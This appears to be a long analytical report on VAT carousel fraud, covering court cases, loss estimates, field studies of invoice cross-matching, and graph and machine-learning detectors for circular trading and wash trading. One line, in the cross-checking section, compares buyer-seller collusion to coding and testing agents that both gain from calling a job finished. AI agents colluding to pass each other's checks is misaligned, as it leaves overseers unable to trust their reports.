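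The money is harder to disguise. Broker 2 pays for the second batch with VAT included, and the payment passes through the buffer to Broker 1, which uses it to pay its suppliers in the first chain. From there the money leaves the country. The amounts in the two chains need not match, and the firms may split or combine payments, but Andrew and Baer say that the money in a contra chain always moves in a circle. Where no goods exist, the payments may be the best evidence, but they usually pass through foreign banks, whose records are hard for investigators to obtain.

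### A two-man firm with £108 million in sales

In 2006, when British losses were at their peak, the UK tax authority HMRC refused to refund £6.8 million to a two-person company. Andrew and Baer report that the company had registered for VAT to trade in one commodity, then quickly switched to computer processors. It sold these outside the manufacturers' authorised channels to customers in the US and other EU countries. Neither man had any experience of the processor business, yet the company's sales reached £108 million in 44 weeks.

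HMRC withheld the refund and checked the company's transactions. It found that the profit margins were fixed, that third parties were involved in the payments, that the same processors had circulated more than once, and that every transaction started with a missing trader.

These signs can appear even when all the invoices agree. In an ordinary market, a dealer's margin should vary with supply and demand, so a margin that never changes suggests that somebody set the prices in advance. Bajari and Ye used similar reasoning when they looked for bids that costs could not explain. Payments by third parties mean that the money took a different route from the invoices. The strongest evidence is probably that every transaction starts with a missing trader. An honest dealer might be unlucky with one supplier, but bad luck is unlikely to explain every case.

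The British authorities also scanned or stamped selected consignments at the border to detect goods that came through again, which gave them a record that the traders had not written. Total sales could point to fraud too. In 2006, the Dubai subsidiary of a phone manufacturer whose handsets were popular with British fraudsters claimed to have 110% of the Middle Eastern market. Each sale may have had proper paperwork, but together they came to more phones than the region could have bought.

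### The Kittel test

A broker in this position can argue that it committed no fraud. It bought goods, paid the VAT on the invoice, exported the goods and passed the papers on, and another firm failed to pay the tax. But in its 2006 Kittel ruling, the European Court of Justice held that a tax authority may refuse a trader's VAT deduction if the trader knew or should have known that its transaction was connected with VAT fraud.

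HMRC therefore had to link the processor company's purchases to the missing traders' fraud, and then consider what the company's directors knew. It did not need a message in which the directors agreed to take part. HMRC concluded that they had the means of knowing, and that the company had lost its right to deduct the tax. The words "should have known" extend the test beyond open agreement to silent tolerance, including by a firm that avoids asking questions. A German court reasoned similarly in 2016 when it convicted seven former Deutsche Bank managers over trades in carbon permits. It found that they had ignored clear signs of fraud or done too little to stop it.

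Refusing the refund moves the loss from the treasury to the broker. In the phone example, the broker paid 121.20 and sold for 102, so without the refund it loses 19.20. This gives brokers a strong reason to look into their suppliers. It would also ruin an honest firm that unknowingly bought from a fraudulent chain, so the test has to cover what the firm knew as well as its link to the fraud.

Andrew and Baer suggest that such rules affect how much fraud people attempt. Suspicious trading in the UK fell in 2003 and 2004, after Parliament made firms liable for VAT that others in their chain had failed to pay. It rose in early 2005, after an adviser to the European court questioned Britain's legal grounds for refusing refunds, and stayed low in 2007, after the Kittel ruling. We cannot tell from these dates how much effect the ruling had, because in June 2007 the UK also changed who pays the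 VAT on phones and computer chips.

### Investigation Admiral

In April 2021, the tax authority in Coimbra, Portugal, was investigating a company that sold phones, tablets and earphones. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) began operations that June, and the Portuguese authorities passed the case to it. By the end of 2022, investigators had connected the company to nearly 9,000 other legal entities and more than 600 people, according to EPPO's *Largest VAT fraud investigated in EU* (2022). EPPO then charged 12 people and 15 companies over a scheme that it said had run from 2016 to 2022 and reached more than 30 countries (EPPO, 2023).

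EPPO's *Investigation Admiral* (2025) reports that a Lisbon court convicted ten people and 13 companies in May 2025. Three ringleaders received sentences of seven to eight years for crimes that included VAT fraud and forging documents. Another man received five years for recruiting straw men, who lent their names to the companies, and for managing the companies' fictitious operations. The court also convicted a bank employee whom the traders had paid to break the rules against money laundering. This employee was responsible for the bank's checks, so the checks were not independent of the traders, although an overseer might have treated them as if they were.

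The court acquitted the ringleaders of taking part in a criminal organisation and ordered the confiscation of about €80 million, equal to the damage in Portugal. The judgment was still open to appeal when EPPO announced it. EPPO estimates the damage across the whole investigation at €2.9 billion, most of which no court has yet examined.

EPPO started from the people and companies in Admiral and found suspected groups in the Baltic states and Greece that used partly the same organisation and infrastructure. In a similar case, police detained 62 people in October 2026 in Operation Hermes, which concerns estimated losses of at least €410 million. Mobile News' *62 detained in €410m mobile phone VAT fraud investigation* reports that the two suspected groups in Hermes allegedly shared companies. If fraudsters reuse companies in this way, investigators who expose one ring can trace it to another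 whose own records looked sound.

### How much the fraud costs

The latest full estimate for the EU covers 2010 to 2023. *VAT Compliance Gap Due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) Fraud*, from the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, puts the average loss at €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion a year. Peeters (2026) still used this range in *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud*, a May 2026 presentation from the European Commission's tax department.

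The researchers used mirror statistics, which are two countries' separate records of the same trade. If one country records a shipment of phones to another, the other should record its arrival. A missing trader has a reason not to report the arrival, so unexplained differences may indicate fraud, though they may also come from late or careless reporting. The researchers produced their estimates with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

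The upper figure is more than two and a half times the lower one, and the method covers only trade in goods, so it would miss fraud in services. The Commission has hired the research organisation CASE to reduce the uncertainty. In 2022, Europol, the EU's police agency, gave a much higher figure for large-scale organised VAT refund fraud, about €50 billion a year.

Two other official figures are easy to mistake for the yearly cost of carousel fraud. The Brussels Times' *EU faces €200b tax black hole as Commission urges united reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission said in November 2026 that about €125 billion of VAT goes uncollected each year. This figure includes honest errors and every kind of evasion. EPPO's *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026) gives €45 billion as the estimated damage in 981 cases open at the end of 2025. That total includes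 customs fraud and is not a yearly loss.

British figures also depend on the definition. For the peak year, 2005/06, HMRC estimated attempted fraud at £4.5 billion to £5.5 billion and the effect on tax receipts at £3 billion to £4 billion. By 2016/17, its estimate had fallen below £0.5 billion.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports describe only the frauds that somebody caught. If HMRC found fixed margins in many of its cases, it may be that most rings fix their margins, or that rings with fixed margins are more likely to be caught. A ring that varied its prices convincingly might never appear in a case report, so the reports cannot give a true positive rate for any warning sign. They cannot give a false positive rate either, because they do not cover honest firms that also grew quickly or kept their margins steady.

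Even the known cases are hard to study. Di Nicola and colleagues based their account of how the fraud works on 14 cases, chosen because the internet played a significant part and the sources were detailed enough. Experts in seven countries, including France and Germany, could not supply a case that met both conditions. The researchers also found that little case law on VAT fraud is public.

The number of cases depends on how hard prosecutors look. EPPO opened 35% more investigations in 2025 than in 2024, across all types of fraud. According to Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, EPPO's annual report attributes the increase largely to better cooperation with national authorities and a focus on criminal organisations. The increase therefore does not show that fraud grew by 35%. WIFO says its loss estimates often fit the frauds that had come to light, but this comparison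 cannot test the estimates for frauds that remain hidden.

The same problem affects judgments about which controls would have worked. Andrew and Baer report that bogus companies that later committed refund fraud would have failed stricter checks when they applied for a VAT number. That result covers only companies already known to be bogus. To learn how the checks would affect honest traders, a tax authority would also have to run them on the applications of new firms that later paid their tax.

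## Field studies: cross-checking the records of buyer and seller

The buyer's and seller's records of a sale normally check each other, because the two firms gain from opposite errors. In the earlier VAT example, a timber merchant sold wood to a furniture maker for 100 plus 20 in VAT. If the invoice had said 150 plus 30, the furniture maker would have deducted 10 more and the merchant would have owed 10 more. If it had said 50 plus 10, the merchant would have owed 10 less and the furniture maker would have deducted 10 less. Neither false price changes the total tax the two firms pay, so they have no gain to share. The firm that would lose therefore has a reason to insist on the true figure.

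This only works if the seller pays the tax it declares. If the seller expects to pay a fraction q of it, adding 1 to the VAT on the invoice saves the buyer 1 and costs the seller q, so together they gain 1 − q. That gain is zero if the seller is honest (q = 1), but a missing trader pays none of the tax (q = 0), so the pair can split the whole amount.

The interests of buyer and seller also stop being opposed at the end of the chain. A family that buys a table cannot deduct the VAT and has little use for an invoice, so the shop can leave the sale out of its books. The shop then has a reason to hide its purchase of the table too, because a shop that buys many tables and sells few looks suspicious. If the supplier agrees to leave its sale to the shop out of its own books, the two sets of false records will match. The coding and testing agents in the payment example are in a similar position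 if the company rewards both for finishing the job.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, distinguishes unilateral evasion, in which one firm misreports and the two sets of books disagree, from collusive evasion, in which the firms misreport together. A comparison of records can expose only the first:

| What the firms did | Seller's record | Buyer's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
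| Seller understated a sale of 100 | 60 | 100 | Mismatch |
| Buyer overstated a purchase of 100 | 100 | 150 | Mismatch |
| Both left out a sale of 100 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| Seller invoiced goods it never supplied | 100 | 100 | Match |
| Seller declared a sale of 100 but kept the VAT | 100 | 100 | Match |

### Audit letters in Chile

When Pomeranz studied Chile, most firms kept handwritten books, and the tax authority could compare a buyer's books with a seller's only during an audit. Starting in late 2008, the authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, warning that irregularities could lead to an audit. Another 306,600 firms received no letter. The warned firms' median declared VAT rose by about 12%, and the effect faded over roughly 15 months. A letter about the authority's website, sent to about 18,500 other firms, had no such effect.

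Pomeranz then examined which sales the firms had been hiding. Among 133,156 firms that sold to both businesses and consumers, the warning raised the chance that a firm declared more consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to businesses, the rise was 0.12 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An audit is more likely to uncover a hidden sale if the buyer has a record of it, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, they should have corrected their business sales more. Pomeranz concludes that they had hidden fewer business sales before the warning because an audit could find those sales in the buyers' records.

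Another possible reading is that buyer and seller colluded. If both had left out a sale, they might not have feared an audit, and the letter would have changed nothing. Pomeranz argues that this kind of collusion does not pay in the middle of a chain, but a second experiment suggests that it did occur among very small firms.

For that experiment, the authority chose 5,600 mostly rural firms with suspicious tax returns and warned half of them that an audit was coming. Auditors reached only about 27% of the 5,600, partly because of an earthquake, and collected the names of 2,829 trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the warned firms' customers showed no significant change. The threat of an audit probably set the warned firms' interests against their suppliers' again, by leading the firms to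 demand invoices to support their deductions and so forcing the suppliers to declare sales that both sides had been leaving out. This explains the results better than news of the audits spreading, which should have affected the customers too.

### Mismatch notices in Ecuador

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied the first large-scale use by Ecuador's tax authority of electronic records that it could compare without an audit. The authority was checking company income tax returns, but much of the evidence came from VAT returns, in which firms list their purchases from each supplier. Adding up all the customers' purchases from a supplier gives a minimum figure for that supplier's revenue. The authority also used data from card companies, banks and customs. In 24% of company tax returns, the firm reported less revenue than these outside sources showed.

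In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed nearly 8,000 notices asking firms to correct their returns. Only 11% to 19% of the firms did so, depending on the round. Some emails never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

In two of the three rounds, the authority told each firm how much revenue it had found. In those rounds, firms that raised their reported revenue did so by about 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of the firms that amended their returns matched the authority's figure exactly. In the round where the authority did not disclose the figure, the increase was 36 cents per dollar, and only 6% matched. When firms knew how much revenue the authority could prove, they seem to have reported that amount and little more.

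The firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, most often under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. Taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy. The notices raised about $2 million in additional tax, compared with about $23 million if the firms that amended their returns had changed only their revenue.

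An honest firm that had forgotten part of its business would also have to add both revenue and costs. Carrillo and colleagues cannot entirely rule out such mistakes, but 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. The profit margins on the added business were also unrelated to those the firms had reported before.

The notices exposed firms whose records contradicted their customers' records, but could not expose a firm if its customers had agreed to leave out the same sales.

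### Invoice mills in Pakistan

Waseem (2020), in *Overclaimed Refunds, Undeclared Sales, and Invoice Mills*, used a tax cut to estimate how much false trade firms were reporting. In July 2005 Pakistan cut VAT from 15% to zero throughout the supply chains of five export industries, including textiles and leather. An honest firm had no reason to report less trade afterwards. But relative to other industries, the reported purchases of firms in these supply chains fell by about a third and their reported sales by about a fifth.

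Waseem estimated from these changes that the five industries had evaded 77% of the VAT due on their sales to consumers. In the journal version, Waseem (2023) put evasion at 31% to 46% of potential revenue. The evidence that firms misreported on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

Some of the false trade came from invoice mills, which Waseem identified as firms the tax authority had suspended or blacklisted. In 2004 their invoices carried 8.9 billion rupees of VAT, and exporters claimed 8.6 billion of it as refunds. Shortly before the tax cut, the mills' reported purchases jumped from about 5 billion rupees a month to 30 billion, then fell to 3.6 billion in July. A real trader would have preferred to wait until the goods were free of VAT, but the mills were selling tax credits, which were about to become worthless.

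These figures may understate the mills' business with domestic firms, because the authority may have looked harder for mills that served exporters.

Firms can also produce matching false records without a mill. Suppose a cloth maker sells cloth for 100 to a shop that wants no record of the purchase, but makes out the invoice to an exporter for 100 plus 15 in VAT. The cloth maker declares the sale and pays the 15, and the exporter claims the 15 back. The shop sells the cloth without declaring it. The cloth maker's and exporter's records agree, and the tax authority can confirm that the cloth maker paid the VAT. But the exporter never received the cloth, and the treasury ends up with no tax on goods sold at home. VAT officials call this a flying invoice, and Waseem notes that cross-matching cannot detect it.

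### Refusing claims before paying them

Until 2008 Pakistan's tax authority could check only whether an exporter claimed to have bought more from a supplier than the supplier had sold in total. It could not compare individual invoices. From July 2008 firms had to submit electronic summaries of their purchases and sales, broken down by trading partner, and software called CREST compared them.

Shah (2023), in *Using Computerized Information to Enforce VAT*, reports that fraud continued because dealers in fake invoices made sure that the buyer's and seller's summaries matched. Shah, who also works for the tax authority, distinguishes checking that the summaries match from checking that the reported sale took place. CREST attempts the second check by tracing a supplier's suppliers several steps back and comparing VAT returns with customs and income tax records. This can show that a sale is implausible,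 for example because nobody in the chain appears to have obtained any goods, but the software still relies on records.

The authority already used CREST to reject exporters' refund claims. If a domestic firm used a suspicious invoice to reduce its tax bill, however, the authority had to audit the firm and then recover the money. It audited at most 5% of firms a year, and Shah cites recovery rates after audit as low as 2%. The penalty for fraud equalled the tax evaded. With those figures, a firm that claimed 100 rupees on a fake invoice could expect to lose

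0.05 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.2 rupees

apart from legal fees and the price of the invoice.

In July 2013 a change in the law let the authority reject domestic firms' claims as soon as CREST flagged them. Shah compared these firms with exporters, which had faced the same checks for years. The domestic firms' claims for VAT on local purchases fell by about half. Of 37,562 domestic firms that Shah followed throughout the period, 13% stopped claiming, compared with 2% of the exporters. Three quarters of the domestic firms that stopped claiming also stopped reporting any sales, and Shah concludes that they had existed only to issue invoices.

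The fall in claims doesn't measure proven fraud. Once CREST flagged an invoice, the buyer had to show that it was genuine, so some honest firms may have lost deductions because of a dishonest supplier. Some of the firms that stopped reporting may have been real businesses that closed. Shah also estimates that net VAT revenue rose by at least 10%, but the estimate only compares tax payments before and after the reform, without a comparison group.

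CREST had been producing the same warnings since 2008, so Shah attributes the change mainly to the authority's new power to act on them. We cannot tell from the study how much simple matching would have achieved if the authority could have refused mismatched claims immediately.

### Cross-border data in the EU

In the EU, the two records of a cross-border sale go to different tax authorities. A firm that sells goods free of VAT to a business in another member state must file a list of such customers and the total it sold to each. The authorities exchange these lists through the VAT Information Exchange System (VIES), and the buyer's authority can compare them with the purchases the buyer declared. But firms usually file the lists monthly or quarterly, so a missing trader may have disappeared before anyone compares the records.

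Council Directive 2025/516, adopted in March 2025 as part of a reform called VAT in the Digital Age, will replace the lists with reports on individual transactions. From 1 July 2030, sellers must issue a machine-readable invoice within ten days of each cross-border business sale and report its details electronically to their tax authority. Countries that already had digital reporting systems for domestic sales have until 2035 to align them with the EU standard. The directive allows other countries to introduce domestic reporting but does not require it.

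Shah suggests that software like CREST could also curb carousel fraud in the EU. The Pakistani results are only a rough guide, because in Pakistan a single authority received both sides' records and decided whether to allow the claim.

Faster reporting would help most with timing. In the phone example, the authorities would learn within days that a foreign supplier had sold phones for 100 to the missing trader. If the missing trader truthfully declared this purchase, which would cost it nothing, the two reports would match. If the country also required reports of domestic sales, its authority could see that the missing trader owed 20 before the broker claimed its refund of 20.20. The authority would still have to check whether the missing trader had paid the 20, and it would need the power to withhold the refund if not.

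Matching invoices show only that the buyer and seller reported the same sale. In the Supernova investigation, where smartphone boxes turned out to contain stones, both firms could have reported the same number of phones at the same price on the same day, and an inspector would have had to open the boxes to discover that there were no phones.

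## Field studies: finding rings in transaction graphs

Suppose firm A sells a batch of phones to firm B for 100, B sells it to firm C for 101, and C sells it back to A for 102. Each buyer's record matches its seller's, so comparing invoices reveals nothing wrong. The only odd thing about the accounts is that a lot of money passes through each firm and almost none stays. A firm's gross flow is the sum of the money it received and the money it paid, and its net flow is the difference.

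| Firm | Received | Paid | Gross flow | Net flow | Net ÷ gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 102 | 202 | 2 | 0.010 |
| B | 101 | 100 | 201 | 1 | 0.005 |
| C | 102 | 101 | 203 | 1 | 0.005 |

At a VAT rate of 20%, B and C each owe 0.20 and A reclaims 0.40. The treasury gets nothing from sales of 303, and all three tax returns are correct.

A low ratio doesn't show that a firm is dishonest, because an honest wholesaler that buys goods from a factory for 100 and sells them to a shop for 101 has the same ratio as B. An auditor who examines only B finds one supplier, one customer and a thin margin. The auditor needs the other firms' invoices to learn that B's customer also supplies B's supplier. In a transaction graph of all three firms, the sales form a ring, and no money enters or leaves the group.

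### Searching for cycles

A computer can quickly tell whether a graph contains a cycle, but listing every cycle can take far too long. Eight firms that all sell to one another form 16,064 different cycles, and twenty such firms form about 350 quadrillion. Most firms trade with only a few others, but a tax authority may have to search hundreds of thousands of firms. Two firms may also exchange hundreds of invoices, and each invoice creates another version of every cycle that passes between them.

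Dates narrow the search, because a batch of phones can go round a ring only if each firm sells it after buying it. If the dates of eight sales in a cycle were random, they would fall in order round the ring in only one case out of 5,040. A strict rule about dates is risky, though, because firms that trade only on paper may not have dated their invoices in a sensible order.

Following individual items narrows the search further. *NFT Wash Trading* (2022) looks for cycles in the sales of NFTs, unique digital tokens whose sales are recorded, with times, on a public blockchain. Its algorithm draws a separate graph for each token, so sales of different tokens cannot form a false cycle. Phones rarely have such a history, although the British officers who stamped consignments at the border were creating one.

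### Deleting cycles in Telangana

Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, worked with tax data from the Indian state of Telangana. In the fraud they describe, the ring hides the theft but does not carry it out. A dealer leaves some sales and purchases out of its tax returns, and soon pays suspiciously little tax for its size. It then registers fictitious firms in the names of acquaintances and reports large sales among them. These sales add almost no tax, but they bury the transactions that investigators need to examine. The algorithm therefore deletes the cycles and gives investigators what is left:

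1. Sort the invoices by time and start with an empty graph, in which the value of each arrow will be the tax on one sale.
2. Add the oldest remaining invoice and check whether it closes a cycle. The graph had no cycles before, so any new cycle must pass through this invoice, and the search can start from its buyer and look only for paths back to its seller.
3. If the invoice closes several cycles, choose the one with the smallest gap between its largest and smallest tax amounts.
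4. Remove that cycle and check again. When no cycles remain, return to step 2.

The choice in step 3 matters because two cycles may share an invoice. Deleting the shared invoice breaks both cycles, while deleting a different invoice from each leaves investigators a different set of sales to examine. Tax officials had noticed that dealers fabricate sales and purchases with almost equal tax so that they owe no tax on them. A cycle of nearly equal amounts is therefore the most likely to be fabricated.

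The algorithm finds this cycle without listing every cycle. It searches for the path from buyer back to seller whose smallest invoice is as large as possible, and saves that path. It then deletes every invoice at least as large as the largest one on the path, and repeats the search until no path is left. Mathews and colleagues prove that the cycle with the smallest gap is always among those saved.

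In the example of A, B and C, the tax amounts are 20, 20.20 and 20.40. Subtracting 20 from each breaks the cycle and leaves only 0.20 and 0.40. (The paper's description has the algorithm subtract the gap, here 0.40, but that would leave the cycle in place, so the smallest amount is presumably what Mathews and colleagues meant.)

With m invoices and n dealers, the running time in the worst case is proportional to

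(m + n) × m² × log n

When invoices far outnumber dealers, doubling the number of invoices makes the search take about eight times as long. The search is manageable for a group already under suspicion. The rings in the Telangana data had two to eight dealers and usually several hundred transactions a month.

Mathews and colleagues tried the algorithm on eight dealers the authorities already knew were trading in circles. After the algorithm removed the cycles, officials examined the remaining sales together with the dealers' purchases from outside the state. They concluded that the dealers should have paid 311 million rupees in tax but had paid 44.7 million, mainly because they had reported fictitious exports and sales to other states.

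The case shows that the algorithm can help explain a known ring. The test included no honest group, so it gives no false positive rate. If a paper mill sold cardboard to a box maker and bought boxes from it, the algorithm would delete those honest sales as readily as fabricated ones.

### Learning a vector for each dealer

To find unknown rings, the state would have to search all its taxpayers. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (Mehta, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) covers 77.8 million invoices from 388,448 taxpayers. That is far too many for an algorithm whose running time can grow with the cube of the number of invoices, so the researchers first divided the graph into small groups. Investigators could then delete cycles within each group.

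They merged the invoices between each pair of dealers into one link without a direction. A program called node2vec then took many random walks along the links from every dealer. It gave each dealer a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusted the vectors so that dealers that often appeared on the same walks had similar ones. A second program, DBSCAN, marked each dense group of vectors as a cluster.

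Mehta and colleagues report finding several communities of circular traders, and show one in detail. But they had no labels showing which dealers were guilty, and they give no measure of accuracy. Dealers with similar vectors trade in the same part of the network, but so do an honest manufacturer and its regular suppliers. The study therefore shows that the method can process a whole state's invoices, but not how many of its clusters are fraudulent.

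### Scoring every firm in Bulgaria

*Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population-scale VAT networks* (Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues, 2021) used labels from the Bulgarian tax authority, which keeps a list of high-risk firms. In an average month, the list contained about 1% of taxpayers. The researchers used the returns of all 312,762 VAT-registered taxpayers from January 2016 to November 2017 to predict which would be on the list in December 2017.

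The researchers first scored each firm by its estimated probability of being high-risk, without analysing which groups it belonged to. They used XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were 49 facts about each firm, including its industry, staff, labour costs and the number and value of its transactions of each type. Because high-risk firms were rare, the researchers repeated randomly chosen examples of them until the training data were balanced.

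The next step combined these scores with the trade between firms in a matrix, a table with one row and one column for every firm:

L = D_τ^(−1/2) Ã D_τ^(−1/2) + α p̂p̂ᵀ

where Ã = A + Aᵀ and D_τ = D + τI. The symbols have the following meanings:

- **A** holds the sales. Its entry in row i and column j is the value of firm i's sales to firm j in December 2017.
- **Aᵀ** is A with its rows and columns swapped, so each entry of **Ã** is the total trade between two firms in both directions.
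- **D** has each firm's total trade on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Firm i's total is dᵢ.
- **τ** is the average of these totals, and **I** has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. **D_τ** therefore adds the average firm's trade to every firm's own total. The power −1/2 means one divided by the square root of each diagonal entry.
- **p̂** is the column of first scores, and **p̂p̂ᵀ** is the table of every pair of scores multiplied together.
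- **α** sets how much the first scores count. The researchers chose 0.01.

For two firms i and j, the formula comes to

Lᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ ÷ √((dᵢ + τ)(dⱼ + τ)) + α p̂ᵢp̂ⱼ

Suppose two firms each trade 100 in total, 50 of it with each other, and τ is also 100. The first part is 50/200, or 0.25. If both firms have a first score of 0.9, the second part adds 0.01 × 0.81, or 0.0081.

Dividing by the firms' totals prevents a few huge companies from dominating the matrix, and adding τ prevents tiny firms from doing so. Without τ, two firms whose only trade is a sale of 1 between them would have a link of 1, twice as strong as the first pair's link of 50/100, or 0.5. With τ at 100, their link is about 0.01. The second part of the formula adds a small amount to the link between every pair of suspicious firms, even if they have never traded.

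This matrix is a graph Laplacian, which the researchers adjusted with the term containing the scores. They calculated 200 of its eigenvectors. An eigenvector u is a list of numbers, one for each firm, that multiplying by L only rescales, so that Lu = λu for a single number λ. Multiplying by L replaces each firm's number with a weighted sum of the numbers of the firms linked to it, so closely linked firms tend to have similar numbers in the eigenvectors with the largest λ.

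The eigenvectors gave each firm 200 coordinates that described its place in the network. The researchers ran XGBoost again on these coordinates instead of the original 49 facts to produce the second and final score. The whole calculation took almost three hours on a laptop.

The method looks for groups rather than rings, because Ã adds up trade in both directions and so discards who sold to whom. A ring in which firm A sells to B, B to C and C to A would look the same as an ordinary arrangement with no cycle, in which A supplies B and C, and B also supplies C.

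### What the Bulgarian results measure

About 64% of the firms on the December list had been on it in November, so predicting them was fairly easy. Predicting which firms would join the list for the first time was harder. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud*, a later version of the study, gives the number of new entrants as 500. The last two columns below follow from that number and the researchers' counts.

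| Highest-ranked firms flagged | New entrants among them | Precision | Share of the 500 new entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 8% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 500 | Over 120 | About 24% | About 24% |
| 2,000 | Over 140 | About 7% | About 28% |

According to the abstract of the later version, the method "detects around 50 percent of the VAT fraud". The closest figure in the results is the 50% precision among the top 200 firms, 100 of which were new entrants, but the true positive rate at that point was 20%. It stayed below 30% even when the method flagged 2,000 firms. For an authority that can audit only 50 firms, 80% precision is still very useful.

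These figures also measure agreement with the authority's suspicions, not proven fraud. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, the authority marks 15,000 returns as high-risk each month, narrows them down to 500, and identifies about 100 taxpayers as fraudsters through audits. The researchers consider their own result better because their method found 100 firms among its top 200. But those firms were only on a list of suspects, so they aren't directly comparable to taxpayers who had failed an audit.

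Some of the agreement may be circular, because the facts behind the first score are among the criteria that the authority uses to assess risk. The program may therefore have learned partly to imitate the authority's rules. If those rules don't catch a ring, its firms count as honest in both the training data and the test. The opposite error is also possible, because a flagged firm that never joined the list may be a fraudster whom nobody has audited. Random audits would help settle both questions, but the researchers note that many tax authorities do not conduct them and that some legally cannot.

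The second score predicted the list better than the first, which the researchers take as evidence that the network adds information. The comparison may understate how much it adds, because the first score already used some network information. Its 49 facts included each firm's average number of trading partners and the share of its trade with high-risk firms.

Another method in the later version repeatedly splits the network in two, and may be more useful to an authority that wants to investigate whole groups. It produced 17 clusters in which more than 10% of the firms were already known to be high-risk. The clusters rarely had more than 30 members, and in most of them between 23% and 83% of the firms were high-risk. The method was worse at ranking individual firms, finding no more than 100 new entrants among 2,000.

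### Wash trading on Polymarket

A group can create false records without completing a cycle. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such groups on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay one dollar if a stated event happens. In a wash trade, colluding accounts, or accounts owned by one person, trade without changing their combined position. The blockchain correctly records the trade, but the record gives a false impression of public interest.

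During the period studied, users could open many Polymarket accounts without proving their identity and trade without fees. Many also expected Polymarket to issue a cryptocurrency and give it to active traders, so they had a reason to inflate their trading.

Wash traders usually close their positions, meaning they get rid of the shares they have bought, so that they can reuse the money. Sirolly and colleagues therefore gave each account an initial score, x⁰, equal to the fraction of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. They counted a position as closed when it fell to 0.5% or less of its peak.

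Many honest traders also close their positions, so the method then considers whom each account trades with. It repeatedly updates every account's score:

xᵢ ← ½ (x⁰ᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here bᵢⱼ is the fraction of account i's trading that it did with account j. The new score is the average of the account's own initial score and its counterparties' current scores, weighted by how much it traded with each. Sirolly and colleagues prove that the scores always converge to a single set of values. On the Polymarket data, they converged in twelve rounds.

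Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other each start with a score of 1 and stay there. An honest market maker, a trader who constantly offers to buy and sell, may also start at 1. But if its customers' scores settle at an average of 0.3, its own score settles at ½ × (1 + 0.3), or 0.65.

The method flags a trade only if both accounts' scores reach a threshold. For each market, it chooses the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates the flagged accounts from everyone else. If more than 10% of the flagged accounts' trading involves outsiders at every threshold in that range, it flags nothing in that market.

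This rule flagged no trades in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 US presidential election. Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, had estimated that about a third of the trading on that election was probably wash trading. The absence of flags shows only that the method could not isolate a closed group in those markets.

Across all markets from November 2022 to October 2025, the method flagged 24.2% of the shares traded. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by the middle of 2025, and rose to about 20% that October. The method flagged 45% of shares traded in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. These percentages are based on the number of shares rather than their dollar value, and wash traders often used shares that cost a fraction of a cent. In one market on a Romanian presidential candidate, users traded 326.5 million shares worth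 only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of them.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) applied the same method to more recent trades, up to September 2026, and flagged 13.8% of the shares in the markets they studied. This does not show that wash trading had declined since the earlier study, because they covered a different selection of markets and calculated the scores from those markets alone.

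Nobody has a list of which Polymarket trades were genuine, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for other evidence to check their method's scores against. They found 1,028 accounts linked by direct transfers of money, which strongly suggests a common owner, and the method had flagged 99.9% of the trading among them. This is firmer support than agreement with a risk list, because the transfers played no part in the scores. However, it mainly shows that the method catches known groups, and does not show how often it flags honest traders.

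### Comparison with simpler detectors

*Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) describes a detector that depends on cycles. It looks for groups of accounts in which a path of trades leads from each account to every other. Within each group, it searches for sets of trades that leave each account's position almost unchanged, which amounts to testing for low net flow relative to gross flow.

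When Sirolly and colleagues adapted this cycle detector to Polymarket, it found only 26.5% of the trading that their own method had flagged, while their method found 80.5% of what the cycle detector flagged. One reason for the difference is that many chains of wash trades begin or end with an outsider. In one market, 16 accounts bought 95 shares from outsiders, passed them along a chain of 985 trades, and sold them to outsiders, so the chain as a whole never returned to its starting point.

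The cycle detector did better on some groups. Among 890 accounts that traded in triangles, it flagged 72% of the trading, while the scoring method flagged 9%. Some of these triangles had failed to close, and the accounts left holding shares started with a score of zero and pulled their partners' scores below the threshold. The scoring method also completely missed a group of 1,816 accounts. In one market, the group's central account kept at least 3,000 shares through hours of back-and-forth trading, and Sirolly and colleagues note that traders can use such a reserve to avoid closing their positions. An exchange would therefore catch more by using both detectors.

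Detectors that look only for direct self-trades find much less. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) counted trades in which one account was on both sides, and pairs of trades in which two accounts swapped roles within about four minutes. In 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026, these made up 0.97% of trading in the median market and 22.2% in the highest. Dubach calls the figures a lower bound because the rule cannot detect patterns that involve more than two accounts.

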